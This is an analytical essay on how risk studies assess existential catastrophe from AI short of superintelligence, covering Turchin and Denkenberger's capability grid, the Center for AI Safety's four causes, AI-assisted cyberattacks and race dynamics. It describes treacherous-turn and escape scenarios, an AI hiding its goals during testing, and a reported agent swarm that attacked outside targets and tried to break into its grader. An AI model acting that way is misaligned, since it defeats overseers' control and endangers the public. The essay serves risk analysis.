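# Existential risk from AI short of superintelligence: what the main risk analyses assume and conclude

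## What these analyses ask and how they try to cover every pathway

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that developing or using AI causes human extinction or otherwise permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The best-known arguments for it assume superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every domain, and conclude that people could not control such a system. A smaller group of analyses examines whether AI short of superintelligence could cause an irreversible catastrophe. This category ranges from single-purpose tools to systems that match or beat experts in many fields but not all.

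Researchers reach different answers partly because they define catastrophe differently and make different assumptions about what AI can do and what people will let it do. Some also use methods that cannot support the conclusions readers draw from them.

### Three ways to lose the future

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three possible endpoints of an existential catastrophe. Extinction means that no living human remains. In an irreversible collapse, people survive but have permanently lost the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation, even one unlike the present one. In permanent disempowerment, people also survive, possibly in comfort, but humanity has lost its say over its own future and has no realistic way to get it back.

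Unlike the other endpoints, disempowerment does not require a disaster. People and institutions could hand decisions to automated systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could reverse the arrangement. People often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change their minds, so delegation amounts to disempowerment only if they permanently lose that power.

A global catastrophe, unlike an existential one, is very large worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. A pandemic that killed four billion people, about half the world, would be far worse than anything in recorded history. But the roughly four billion survivors, about as many people as were alive in the mid-1970s, would still have farmland, libraries and many engineers. If they could rebuild, even over centuries, the pandemic would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. The Black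 Death, a partial precedent, killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population, and European civilisation did not collapse.

The same type of disaster can be existential in one case and not in another. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a study of how people might lose control of AI, uses a nuclear winter that causes a prolonged agricultural collapse as its example of an existential catastrophe. A shorter nuclear winter might kill billions and leave survivors who could recover. The two cases differ in whether the loss is permanent, which is hard to establish because, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, a society that has not recovered by some date might still recover later.

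This makes extinction in particular hard to argue for. People live scattered across the planet, and some depend far less than others on power grids and global trade. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction must therefore explain how it could start a war or crash an economy, why nobody would stop the harm as it spread, and why no group anywhere would survive it, with separate evidence for each step.

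### From single-purpose tools to superintelligence

AI capability can be ranked in levels, with single-purpose tools, such as a chess program, at the bottom. General-purpose models, which can write, program and analyse documents, come next. A human-level system would do most intellectual work about as well as a competent person, and superintelligence is far above that. Some risk analyses use levels like these directly, including Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 classification, a grid of AI levels and agents.

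However, real AI systems do not advance evenly. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four machine checks of it, all without errors. Mathematicians do not yet fully understand the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding will be arduous. Two weeks later OpenAI released a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, an open problem in topology.

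Models of the same generation make mistakes on short questions that most people can answer in a minute or two, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a group counted as solved only if a model answered all four variants correctly on each of four tries.

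The test is not a fair sample of easy tasks, because it includes only questions that at least one model had already failed. People made mistakes too. Individual human raters, with one try each, got 90.8% of the original questions right. The difference in where people and models went wrong is more telling. In the wider pool of candidate questions, people did worst on mathematics, logic and language and best on pictures, while models showed the reverse order. Misread images account for almost three-quarters of the models' wrong answers.

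AI performance is uneven in paid work as well. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its coding agents succeed at 79% of jobs that involve monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involve writing the code that serves a model to its users. Such figures change quickly. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share that agents finished without help rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October.

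Such systems are not superintelligent, since the definition requires far superhuman performance in practically every domain. But "short of superintelligence" now includes a system that helped to settle a question that generations of number theorists had failed to answer. A system's overall level on the ladder also doesn't predict very well how dangerous it is. Whether AI can help to build a weapon or break into a bank depends on the skills those particular tasks require, and a model may have them even if it still miscounts the mugs.

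### What AI can do and what people let it do

Every analysis of AI risk makes assumptions about both capability and deployment, often without distinguishing them. Capability assumptions are about what AI systems can do, while deployment assumptions are about which tools and machinery people connect the systems to, what people permit them to do and rely on them for, and how many copies are running.

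An AI model's mistakes can do more harm when it is given more control, even if it is no more capable. An engineer at an electricity company might ask a chat service in what order to switch the lines back on after a storm, and get a reply that contains a mistake. The engineer may spot it. But if the company runs the same model as an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little supervision, and gives it the credentials to operate the switches, the mistake goes straight to the power grid. If fifty companies run copies of the model, the same mistake may reach fifty grids.

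Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that identical models can carry quite different risks, depending on what they can reach. They distinguish a system's capability from its autonomy, its access to the outside world, how long it keeps running, and its skill at dealing with people or systems that respond to its moves. A pathway to catastrophe, meaning a causal chain that leads there from the development or use of AI, need not involve all of these. A chatbot with no access to outside systems can still do harm if a user follows its bad advice, or if it gives useful advice to someone who wants to kill people. In the second case, the user supplies the autonomy and the access, and the model does what the user asked. Unless the developers meant it to refuse, this case involves no misalignment, meaning a mismatch between what the system pursues and what its developers or users intended.

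Analyses that don't assume superintelligence depend heavily on the distinction between how capable an AI system is and how people use it. People can lose control of a fairly limited system if they run it at a large enough scale or connect it to important enough decisions, so the absence of superintelligence doesn't rule out existential risk. This is also a reason to be suspicious of some alarming conclusions. A scenario in which weak AI starts a nuclear war may be persuasive almost entirely because it assumes that someone gave the AI influence over the missiles. The scenario's plausibility then depends mostly on whether anyone would do that.

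### Five methods and their limits

Some researchers try to cover all the main pathways, either with a long list or with categories that leave no gaps. Others test one family of pathways in depth. Between them, they use five methods.

The simplest approach is to write a list. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course and effects of AI, published *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which includes selected counterarguments to each argument.

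| Argument | How it runs | One of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | People build highly capable systems whose goals conflict with human welfare, and the systems gain the power to achieve those goals | AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for people |
| Second species | Humans dominate other animals through superior abilities, so AI with superior abilities will dominate humans | Human dominance may come from shared culture, not from individual intelligence |
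| Loss of control via inferiority | AI decides better than people do, so people hand it most decisions and lose control of the future | People already use software far superior to themselves without losing power to it |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices | AI may speed up human participation too |
| Human non-alignment | AI helps some people to bring about a future that most others would find catastrophic | The same is true of anything that gives people power |
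| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of dangerous technologies and puts them in more hands | Technologies that could cause extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI |
| Powerful black boxes | Developers do not understand how their systems work inside, so powerful systems may have catastrophic side effects | The harms may still be too small to threaten humanity |
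| Multi-agent dynamics | AI intensifies forms of competition that leave every party worse off | The effect of AI on most competitive situations is unclear |
| Large impacts | AI will change society enormously, and large changes tend to bring large risks | Electricity also has enormous effects, and nobody treats its producers as an existential risk |
| Expert opinion | Well-placed experts give extinction or similar disempowerment a substantial probability | Most of these experts have no proven skill at such forecasts |

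The list is useful here because few of its entries require superintelligence. The top three require AI that is far better than people at a wide range of tasks. The arguments from catastrophic tools, human non-alignment and competition require only AI that is good at certain things and people who use it badly.

A list of arguments can show that a danger deserves thought, but not that it is likely. Counting the entries is a mistake because, as AI Impacts warns in a footnote, its arguments often describe the same scenario using different concepts, so its ten arguments are not ten separate chances of disaster. Two of them, large impacts and expert opinion, describe no pathway. The list may also be incomplete. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises the possibility that there are not many ways to reach an extinction-level outcome. That could explain why such lists are short, but their compilers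 may also have failed to think of other ways.

Dividing all cases by a yes-or-no question avoids the problem of the missing entry. Critch and Tsimerman do this with a decision tree by intent, and Sienicki and Sienicki with a question about disaster: does the existential outcome involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe, or does it come about without one? Let C be such a catastrophe, let E be any of the three endpoints, and let Q be the chance that humanity avoids all three if C happens. Then

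P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

If the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and there is a 95% chance of avoiding every endpoint after it, the first term is 0.5%. These numbers are only for illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate any. The equation holds whatever the world is like, and its practical value lies in the second term, which includes gradual disempowerment. An analyst who leaves out gradual disempowerment has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that its probability is zero.

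A set of categories can cover every possibility without showing how likely each one is. For example, a meteorite will either hit Lisbon tomorrow or not, but knowing that doesn't help predict whether one will. Similarly, the structure of a decision tree doesn't show whether a box holds most of the risk or none of it. The tree is also complete only for the outcome at the top. A tree that divides up the ways everyone could die has no branch for a future in which humanity survives without influence.

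A third approach is to examine whether someone could destroy humanity, leaving aside who might want to. The analyst picks a means, such as a pathogen or a nuclear arsenal, assumes that someone uses it to the full, and works out whether anyone would survive. Of all the methods, this one sets the highest standard of proof for extinction, because the analyst has to account for remote islands, stored food and people's ability to adapt. A finding that some people would survive implies that no attacker, however clever, could cause extinction by that means alone. It doesn't rule out extinction by several means together, nor does it rule out collapse or disempowerment. A finding that nobody would survive shows that extinction by that means is possible, but not that anyone would attempt it.

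To get a probability, an analyst can break one pathway into steps, estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply the estimates. This is valid even if the steps are not independent, and it lets critics identify which step they think is wrong. But the product is very sensitive to small differences in the estimates. Five steps at 90% each give 59%, while five at 80% give 33%. An analyst who divides the pathway into more steps and lowers each estimate slightly out of modesty can push the product towards zero without any new evidence. The result also covers only the pathway described, so risk from other pathways is additional.

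The last method is to ask experts. AI Impacts reports that median estimates of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment frequently fall in a range such as 0.4% to 5% in the groups it considers, a more than twelvefold spread. Polls show what informed people believe, and that the worry is not confined to a fringe, but they are weak evidence about the risk itself. AI Impacts knows of no group among those it considers that has demonstrated skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. Nobody could have built a track record on this question, because humanity has never had an existential catastrophe against which to score a forecast.

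## Turchin and Denkenberger's 2018 classification by AI capability

Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, tried to list the ways AI could cause a catastrophe at every stage of its development, from the software of their time to a system that has spread across the galaxy. They thought public debate had come to focus on either job losses or a "paperclip maximiser", an imagined superintelligence that destroys humanity in pursuit of an arbitrary goal. In their view, the dangers between these extremes received little attention, and some had dropped out of scientific discussion because they were unfashionable. They hoped a complete classification would renew interest in these neglected risks.

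### A grid of AI levels and causes

The rows of the grid rank AI systems by power. Narrow AI is good at particular tasks, such as playing games or driving cars, but cannot improve itself. "Young" AI has begun to improve itself and is more capable than most people, but is not superintelligent. Mature AI has taken over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger expect AI to grow more powerful over time, so a danger's row also gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare for it.

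The columns sort catastrophes by who or what causes them, which indicates where to aim prevention. People may cause a catastrophe by error, by terrorism, or by taking a risk that looks rational to them, as the owner of an AI company might by putting profit before safety. Turchin and Denkenberger put "rational" in quotation marks because each risk-taker overlooks how many others are taking similar risks. An AI system may cause one through a bug, through goals that conflict with human values, or by faithfully serving malevolent people. Some catastrophes come from several agents interacting, as in an arms race, where restraining one participant doesn't help much. Others have no agent behind them. For example, a system that only answers questions might give advice that looks good but proves disastrous, or humanity might die of something that a better AI could have prevented.

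Six of the eight rows lie below superintelligence. With the ten columns grouped into four, they contain these examples:

| AI level | People | The AI, alone or with its makers | Interacting agents | No agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI of 2018 | Accident in critical infrastructure (error); AI in dangerous biotechnology (terror); decisive strategic advantage through narrow AI (risk-taking) | None | Unemployment caused by AI | AI helps to develop other weapons of mass destruction |
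| Narrow AI: "robotic brains", such as military drones and home robots | Wrong command to a robot army (error); swarms of killer drones (terror); early adoption of untested AI (risk-taking) | Extortion software that improves itself (bug) | An economy that grows without humans | A super-addictive drug; other catastrophic risks go uncontrolled |
| Young AI: human level | None | None | Robots replace humans | Simulations without consciousness replace humans |
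| Young AI: treacherous turn | None | AI kills humans to dominate the world; doomsday weapon for global blackmail | None | None |
| Young AI: jailed | None | AI creates a catastrophe in order to escape | None | None |
| Young AI: hidden | None | AI uses the atoms in human bodies as material | None | None |

The last three rows are stages of a rebellion. At the treacherous turn, an AI system turns against its creators. A jailed AI has done so but is still under their control, and a hidden AI has escaped onto the internet but is not yet powerful enough to take over.

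Some of the placements are odd, so readers can't learn very much from an example's exact cell. Turchin and Denkenberger say in their introduction that they won't discuss technological unemployment, but they give it a cell. They treat it as the start of a slow decline, in which people whose labour has lost its value also lose their sense of worth, withdraw into addictive entertainment and drugs, and have fewer children. Humanity might then be an endangered species in about a century. The doomsday weapon is in the column for AI that serves malevolent people, although in the text the AI itself blackmails humanity.

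### Different dangers at each level, and a peak in the middle

Turchin and Denkenberger count several dozen catastrophe scenarios and conclude that no single safety measure could prevent them all. They also conclude that a different type of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI capability. In the narrow AI scenarios, most of the causes are people and institutions, while in the young AI scenarios the main cause is an AI system's attempt to gain power.

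The grid supports that pattern less strongly than it appears to. Three of the four rows for young AI are defined as stages of a rebellion, so their examples almost have to involve one. Turchin and Denkenberger define only the remaining row, human-level AI, by ability alone, and its examples include no rebellion.

They also estimate that risk will peak between the appearance of the first self-improving AI and the moment when one or more AI systems gain global power. After that they expect it to fall, because the main danger left, a breakdown of an AI on which everything depends, seems improbable to them. Their case for the peak relies on young AI being fairly weak. They guess that about 100 teams are trying to build general AI, that the last will succeed two years after the first, and that the successes will be evenly spaced:

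2 years ÷ 100 teams ≈ 7 days between one success and the next

The first system to start improving itself would have rivals about a week behind it and owners who might switch it off. It would have to deal with both quickly, without time to develop a sophisticated strategy. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that a more advanced system could probably take over without killing anyone, whereas a young one might use a brutal strategy, such as provoking a nuclear war.

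This argument implies that the less capable system is the more dangerous one. But the seven-day figure comes from dividing one guess by another, and with ten teams instead of 100, the gap would be more than ten weeks. The argument also depends on the system being set on winning the race regardless of the harm to people. Carlsmith later tried to assign a probability to this sort of power-seeking.

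Turchin and Denkenberger base their classification on a course of development taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AI improves steadily until one system becomes able to improve itself. That system then outperforms the others by many orders of magnitude and becomes, in effect, a world government. Turchin and Denkenberger also consider other possibilities, including several AI systems that rise together and a human-level AI that never improves itself. But Bostrom and Yudkowsky's course is their baseline, and it determines when the period in which they expect risk to peak starts and ends. If no AI ever gains global power, for example, the period has no end.

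Turchin and Denkenberger's dates are already outdated. They relied on a 2017 survey in which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061, and they placed the start of self-improvement near human level. They define the earliest "young AI" as a system in the first stages of self-improvement, probably with human help. Dario Amodei, who sees AI development from the inside as chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI has been speeding up progress since roughly the summer of 2026. If he is right, models that still misread simple pictures reached something close to the young AI stage about 35 years before 2061.

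A bigger gap is that Turchin and Denkenberger give no probabilities. They leave the relative likelihood of the scenarios to future work, but any claim about when risk peaks depends on it. In a second paper, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) rate AI "red" on a six-colour scale, above full-scale nuclear war and synthetic biology, both "orange". That rating covers AI as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from systems short of superintelligence.

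Without estimates of risk, nobody can tell which of several dozen scenarios deserve the most attention. There is some reason to leave numbers out, since the risk depends on what developers and societies choose to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects on this ground to picturing AI development as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. But an analyst can still estimate the risk given a particular set of choices.

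The classification also counts only human extinction and the end of civilisation as catastrophes. It deliberately leaves out other drastic damage to humanity's potential, so permanent disempowerment does not properly fit. The text does mention a worldwide surveillance state, with the argument that such a society would be fragile and might collapse completely. On the other hand, "the end of civilization" could include a recoverable collapse, which is not an existential catastrophe.

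Turchin and Denkenberger think their list probably lacks some of the most serious scenarios, and they deliberately left out others to avoid giving terrorists ideas. They take the number of scenarios as a sign that more exist. That may well be true, but several dozen very unlikely scenarios could still add up to only a small risk.

### A computer virus with some AI abilities

The narrow AI pathway that they develop furthest is self-spreading malicious software with some AI abilities, which they call a narrow AI virus. It doesn't have its own cell in the grid. They suggest that someone might build it as a weapon against one country's infrastructure, and that it might later spread to the rest of the world, perhaps by accident. Their model is Stuxnet, a sophisticated virus that they attribute to a state.

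Such a virus would have to adapt its behaviour to its surroundings, run on many kinds of hardware and fool people well enough to get past them. It would not need general intelligence or the ability to improve itself. Narrow AI can be far better than people at a single task, and Turchin and Denkenberger give finding software flaws as a possible example. They also expected programs to write convincing messages without fully understanding human language. They based this forecast on the fairly crude text generators of 2018, and it has held up well.

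How much harm the virus does depends on how many machines it can reach and how powerful each one is. When Turchin and Denkenberger wrote, few computer systems could directly injure anyone, so even a highly intelligent virus could have done only limited physical damage. They expected this to change as people automated more machinery and connected it to the internet. A virus could threaten the whole world by infecting a small number of the systems that control nuclear weapons, but it would need enormous numbers of ordinary household devices to do the same. Turchin and Denkenberger think extinction might follow if the virus took over billions of sophisticated, largely autonomous robots, but nobody has built that many. They add that the threat grows if superintelligence arrives late, provided that dangerous hardware has become widespread by then.

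A virus could also do great harm by stopping the computers that people rely on, even if it controlled no dangerous machines. Power generation, transport and food production increasingly can't run without computers, and a long enough failure would leave people without food, heating or medicine. Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilisation to a multicellular organism, in which a very small intervention can kill every cell.

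That comparison assumes what it is supposed to prove. Unlike an animal's cells, people can live on their own, and many farm and fish with little help from computers. The classification itself cites a 2016 paper, co-written by Denkenberger, on feeding everyone if industry is disabled.

Turchin and Denkenberger accept that a computer virus that affected only one kind of target, such as military systems or civilian infrastructure, would not cause extinction. They think a catastrophe would require either many viruses appearing at about the same time or one virus reaching almost every computer and computerised system. The designers would also have to aim for maximum damage, and the attack would have to come as a surprise, because with some warning security companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. Even under these conditions, they conclude only that a global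 catastrophe "is a possible result".

The pathway is weakest after the computers fail, because it does not explain why no group would survive and rebuild. Motive is also a problem. A state that builds a weapon against an enemy has good reason to keep it away from its own hospitals and power stations, while a group that wants to kill everyone will usually have far less money and skill. Turchin and Denkenberger's paper does not cover who would build the virus.

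### The cyber pathway in 2026

By late 2026 attackers had software with several of the abilities that the pathway requires. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Compared with unaided human attackers, the new tools work faster, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run on a large scale. The NCSC had earlier forecast that by 2027 AI would almost certainly increase the number of attacks on systems that lack security fixes.

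The United States has had similar trouble. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) reports that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns against organisations around the world since at least October. Despite the title, the attackers' tools are ordinary AI. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains that an executive order directs the agency to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

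These attacks still fall well short of the virus in the 2018 paper, which spreads by itself, because people are using automated tools to break into organisations. The intrusions the FBI describes end in data theft, not damage to machinery. The FBI counts government and law enforcement among the critical infrastructure sectors under attack, so an attack on "critical infrastructure" need not involve a power station.

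The best evidence against the pathway also comes from the NCSC. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that ordinary good security practice would prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. Defenders are using AI too. Martin reports that the head of the NCSC pointed out in early November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month.

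The step to extinction requires a virus that can get into almost every system. If attacks succeed mainly on neglected systems, though, many well-maintained ones would survive even a very large attack, and people could use them to restore the rest.

The evidence has limits, though. The attacks that the NCSC has seen are "noisy", meaning easy to detect, but the agency warns that future tools may be stealthier. Its sample may also leave out quieter attacks, since unnoticed intrusions go unreported. Organisations have also known about good practice for years without always following it. One of the agency's senior technologists expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. In December the agency published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

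Good practice also helps less when the flaw is in something that well-run organisations share. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent them, is the obvious candidate, because otherwise different systems often rely on the same few methods. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed.

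Of the evidence from 2026, this comes closest to the near-universal weakness that the pathway requires. But a mathematical weakness is not yet a working attack, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice, but on the same day joined two other federal bodies in a statement that found no immediate and widespread threat. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) treats the companies' statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

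The defenders also have a head start. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies told the US government promptly and will not publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards, which researchers designed to withstand quantum computers, and both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027. Turchin and Denkenberger thought this kind of warning could prevent a catastrophe. It will help less if another group finds the same weaknesses before everyone has switched, and Anthropic and OpenAI note that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research.

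In all these cases people direct the AI, or at least want the results. On 12 September 2026, Amodei warned about AI agents that attack without anyone asking them to. He was reacting to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets unrelated to their task and tried to break into the system that was grading their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned than this one, could take over the entire internet through a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

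If he is right, software could soon have the near-universal reach that Turchin and Denkenberger's virus requires, without a malicious designer. But the forecast is one man's worry, and he doesn't show how he arrived at the 6 to 12 months. The earliest date he gives is March 2027, so the forecast can't be tested against the events of 2026. The damage he mentions is also far from extinction: hundreds of billions of dollars, or less than 1% of the world's annual economic output. He expects the damage to grow from there if AI becomes more powerful without adequate guardrails, but he doesn't describe how a hijacked internet would kill everyone.

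The incident shows a gap in the 2018 grid. The grid lists no risks from misaligned AI in its two narrow AI rows or its human-level row, and misalignment first appears when an AI system rebels against its creators. The swarm was misaligned, but it was not superintelligent and did not try to take over the world. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that alignment work cannot solve the problem of narrow AI viruses. This is reasonable for software that does exactly what a malicious person built it to do, but wrong for a swarm whose developers never wanted the attack, because better alignment is one of the main ways to prevent such an attack.

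## The Center for AI Safety's four causes of catastrophe

Turchin and Denkenberger sorted catastrophes by how capable the AI is and by who or what causes them. Five years later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) sorted them by cause alone in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*. They wrote the overview at the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, for a wide audience. Unlike Turchin and Denkenberger, they count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe.

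The Center for AI Safety distinguishes four causes of catastrophe. Malicious use is intentional, meaning that someone sets out to do harm with AI. The AI race is environmental, because competition pushes companies and countries to release unsafe systems or hand control to them, even though nobody wants the result. Organisational failures are accidental and arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations that develop it. Rogue AI is internal, because the danger comes from the system's own goals.

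### How capable the AI has to be

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate the causes with five stories that differ a lot in how capable the AI must be, though they don't rank their scenarios by capability.

| Story | Cause | AI it needs | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioterrorism | Malicious use | A model that designs a new virus and explains how to make and spread it | A pandemic kills millions |
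| Automated warfare | AI race | Systems that plan better than officers and may retaliate without asking | A false alarm starts a war that devastates both sides |
| Autonomous economy | AI race | Systems that do almost all work better than people | People can no longer govern themselves or switch the systems off |
| Weak safety culture | Organisational failure | A model that is very good at hacking | Terrorists steal nuclear and biological secrets |
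| Treacherous turn | Rogue AI | A system that plans well, knows when people are testing it and hides its goals | People may be unable to stop it from harming or killing them |

Of the five stories, only the autonomous economy and the treacherous turn end with people losing control of AI, and both require systems much more capable than those of 2023. The other three end in harm that humanity might recover from.

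Existing AI was enough for some of the dangers in the overview. Models could write disinformation tailored to individual readers, and a drone had probably attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 without human oversight. In 2022 researchers took an AI system for designing medicines and changed it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had produced designs for 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, though someone would still have had to make the chemicals.

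The hacking scenario required AI slightly more capable than what existed at the time, and such AI now exists. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company decided on 7 August that its Astra models might have reached the "critical" threshold for cyber capability in its safety framework. At the other extreme of capability, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher working at 100 times human speed, which might achieve decades of progress in a few months.

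Other analyses examine malicious use and rogue AI in more depth, including RAND's test of whether AI could kill every human, Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, and several studies of coups. The AI race and organisational failure depend more on how people develop and deploy AI than on what it can do.

### Why competing developers cut safety work

Safety work takes time, so a developer that does it thoroughly may release its product after a less careful rival. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition can therefore lead every developer to take risks they would all prefer to avoid. They don't give a numerical example, but a simple one shows how this can happen.

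Suppose that two companies are competing for a market worth $100 billion. If both do full safety work, or both cut it, they split the market evenly. If only one cuts it, that company releases first and takes $80 billion, which leaves $20 billion for the other. But each company that cuts safety work also adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost each of them $200 billion. That is an expected loss of $20 billion for both companies, whichever of them cut the work. Their expected earnings, in billions of dollars, are then:

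| | B does the safety work | B cuts it |
|---|---|---|
| **A does the safety work** | A 50, B 50 | A 0, B 60 |
| **A cuts it** | A 60, B 0 | A 10, B 10 |

Whatever B does, A expects to earn $10 billion more by cutting safety work. If B doesn't cut, A expects $60 billion instead of $50 billion, and if B does, A expects $10 billion instead of nothing. B is in the same position, so both cut and expect $10 billion each, although they would have expected $50 billion each if neither had cut. A company that cuts gains $30 billion of the market and loses $20 billion in expected damage. Its rival loses $50 billion, but the company has no commercial reason to care about that.

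The result depends on the numbers, which are invented. Both companies would do the safety work if each believed that cutting it added more than 15 percentage points to the risk. At 20 points, for example, each company's expected loss would be $40 billion, more than the $30 billion it stood to gain. A fine of more than $10 billion for cutting safety work would also lead both companies to do it, which is the reasoning behind Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for regulation that holds all developers to a common standard.

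Competition therefore prevents caution only when a developer gains more from speed than it expects to lose from a disaster. This is more likely if the developer underestimates the risk or if most of the damage would fall on other people.

Extinction is a harder case to explain, because the people taking the risk would die too. Hendrycks and colleagues answer with a military example. Leaders might believe that automating their weapons brings a 10% chance of extinction, while holding back brings a 99% chance of losing a war. If E is how bad they think extinction would be, L is how bad they think defeat would be, and automation would definitely save them from defeat, they will go ahead when

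10% × E < 99% × L, that is, when E < 9.9 × L

So they will take the risk unless they think extinction is at least 9.9 times as bad as defeat. Some leaders fighting for their country's survival might well go ahead. But the example depends heavily on the 99% figure. If the chance of defeat from holding back were only 10%, they would go ahead only if they thought defeat was worse than extinction. A company that might lose a few months' lead is not in a comparable position to a country that expects to lose a war.

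The military race also creates a danger that depends little on how capable the AI is. As weapons get faster, commanders have less time to respond, so they may let machines retaliate automatically. If their enemies do the same, one false alarm could start a war before anyone can intervene. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an automated system might have launched a counterstrike. They compare such a "flash war" to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to one another and wiped a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes, though the market recovered far more quickly than a bombed city would.

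Hendrycks and colleagues draw their evidence on companies from industrial disasters. Ford, under pressure from foreign carmakers, developed the Pinto in 25 months, with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision. Boeing rushed out an updated aircraft to compete with Airbus, and two crashes killed 346 people. Because these cases were chosen for their bad outcomes, they show that competition can contribute to disasters but not how often it does. Airlines also compete fiercely, yet flying is very safe, partly because regulators insist on it.

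Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a failure to stop AI races would be the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe. They give no probabilities for the four causes, so this ranking is a judgement that readers can't check.

### Why accidents recur in careful organisations

Ending the AI race would not end accidents. The space shuttle Challenger exploded about 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when the space race was largely over. Three months later, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, a state-run plant, after a badly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test. In 1979, a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax spores, killing at least 66 people. None of these organisations was trying to beat a competitor to market, but pressure can also come from other sources. NASA, for example, prioritised keeping up the pace of launches despite evidence of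 potentially fatal flaws in the shuttle.

Hendrycks and colleagues take their main explanation from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are "normal" in complex systems because small faults combine in unforeseen ways. In 1979, a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. Two sensible precautions had interfered with each other when a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed the position of the valves in an emergency water line, and the operators didn't notice that a critical valve was closed.

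Engineers can't check every combination of parts in a complex system in advance. A system with 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible groups of three. Good intentions make people more willing to look for problems but don't help them work out which combinations to examine.

People also get used to warnings and find ways around safety measures that slow them down. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, who disclosed that the US Air Force kept the unlock codes for its intercontinental missiles set to 00000000 until 1977.

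The Center for AI Safety expects AI to be harder to manage than nuclear power because engineers understand reactors much better than developers understand their models. While cleaning up code, OpenAI researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the reward used to train a model, and overnight the model learned to produce hate-filled and sexually explicit text. Other flaws stay hidden for years. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than people do, had a weakness that let amateurs beat it consistently. Developers also can't recall the copies of a dangerous model once it leaks.

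The usual remedy is several layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. This protects much less if the layers share a weakness. If each of three layers misses one problem in ten, only one problem in a thousand gets past all three when they fail independently, but one in ten does when they all miss the same problems.

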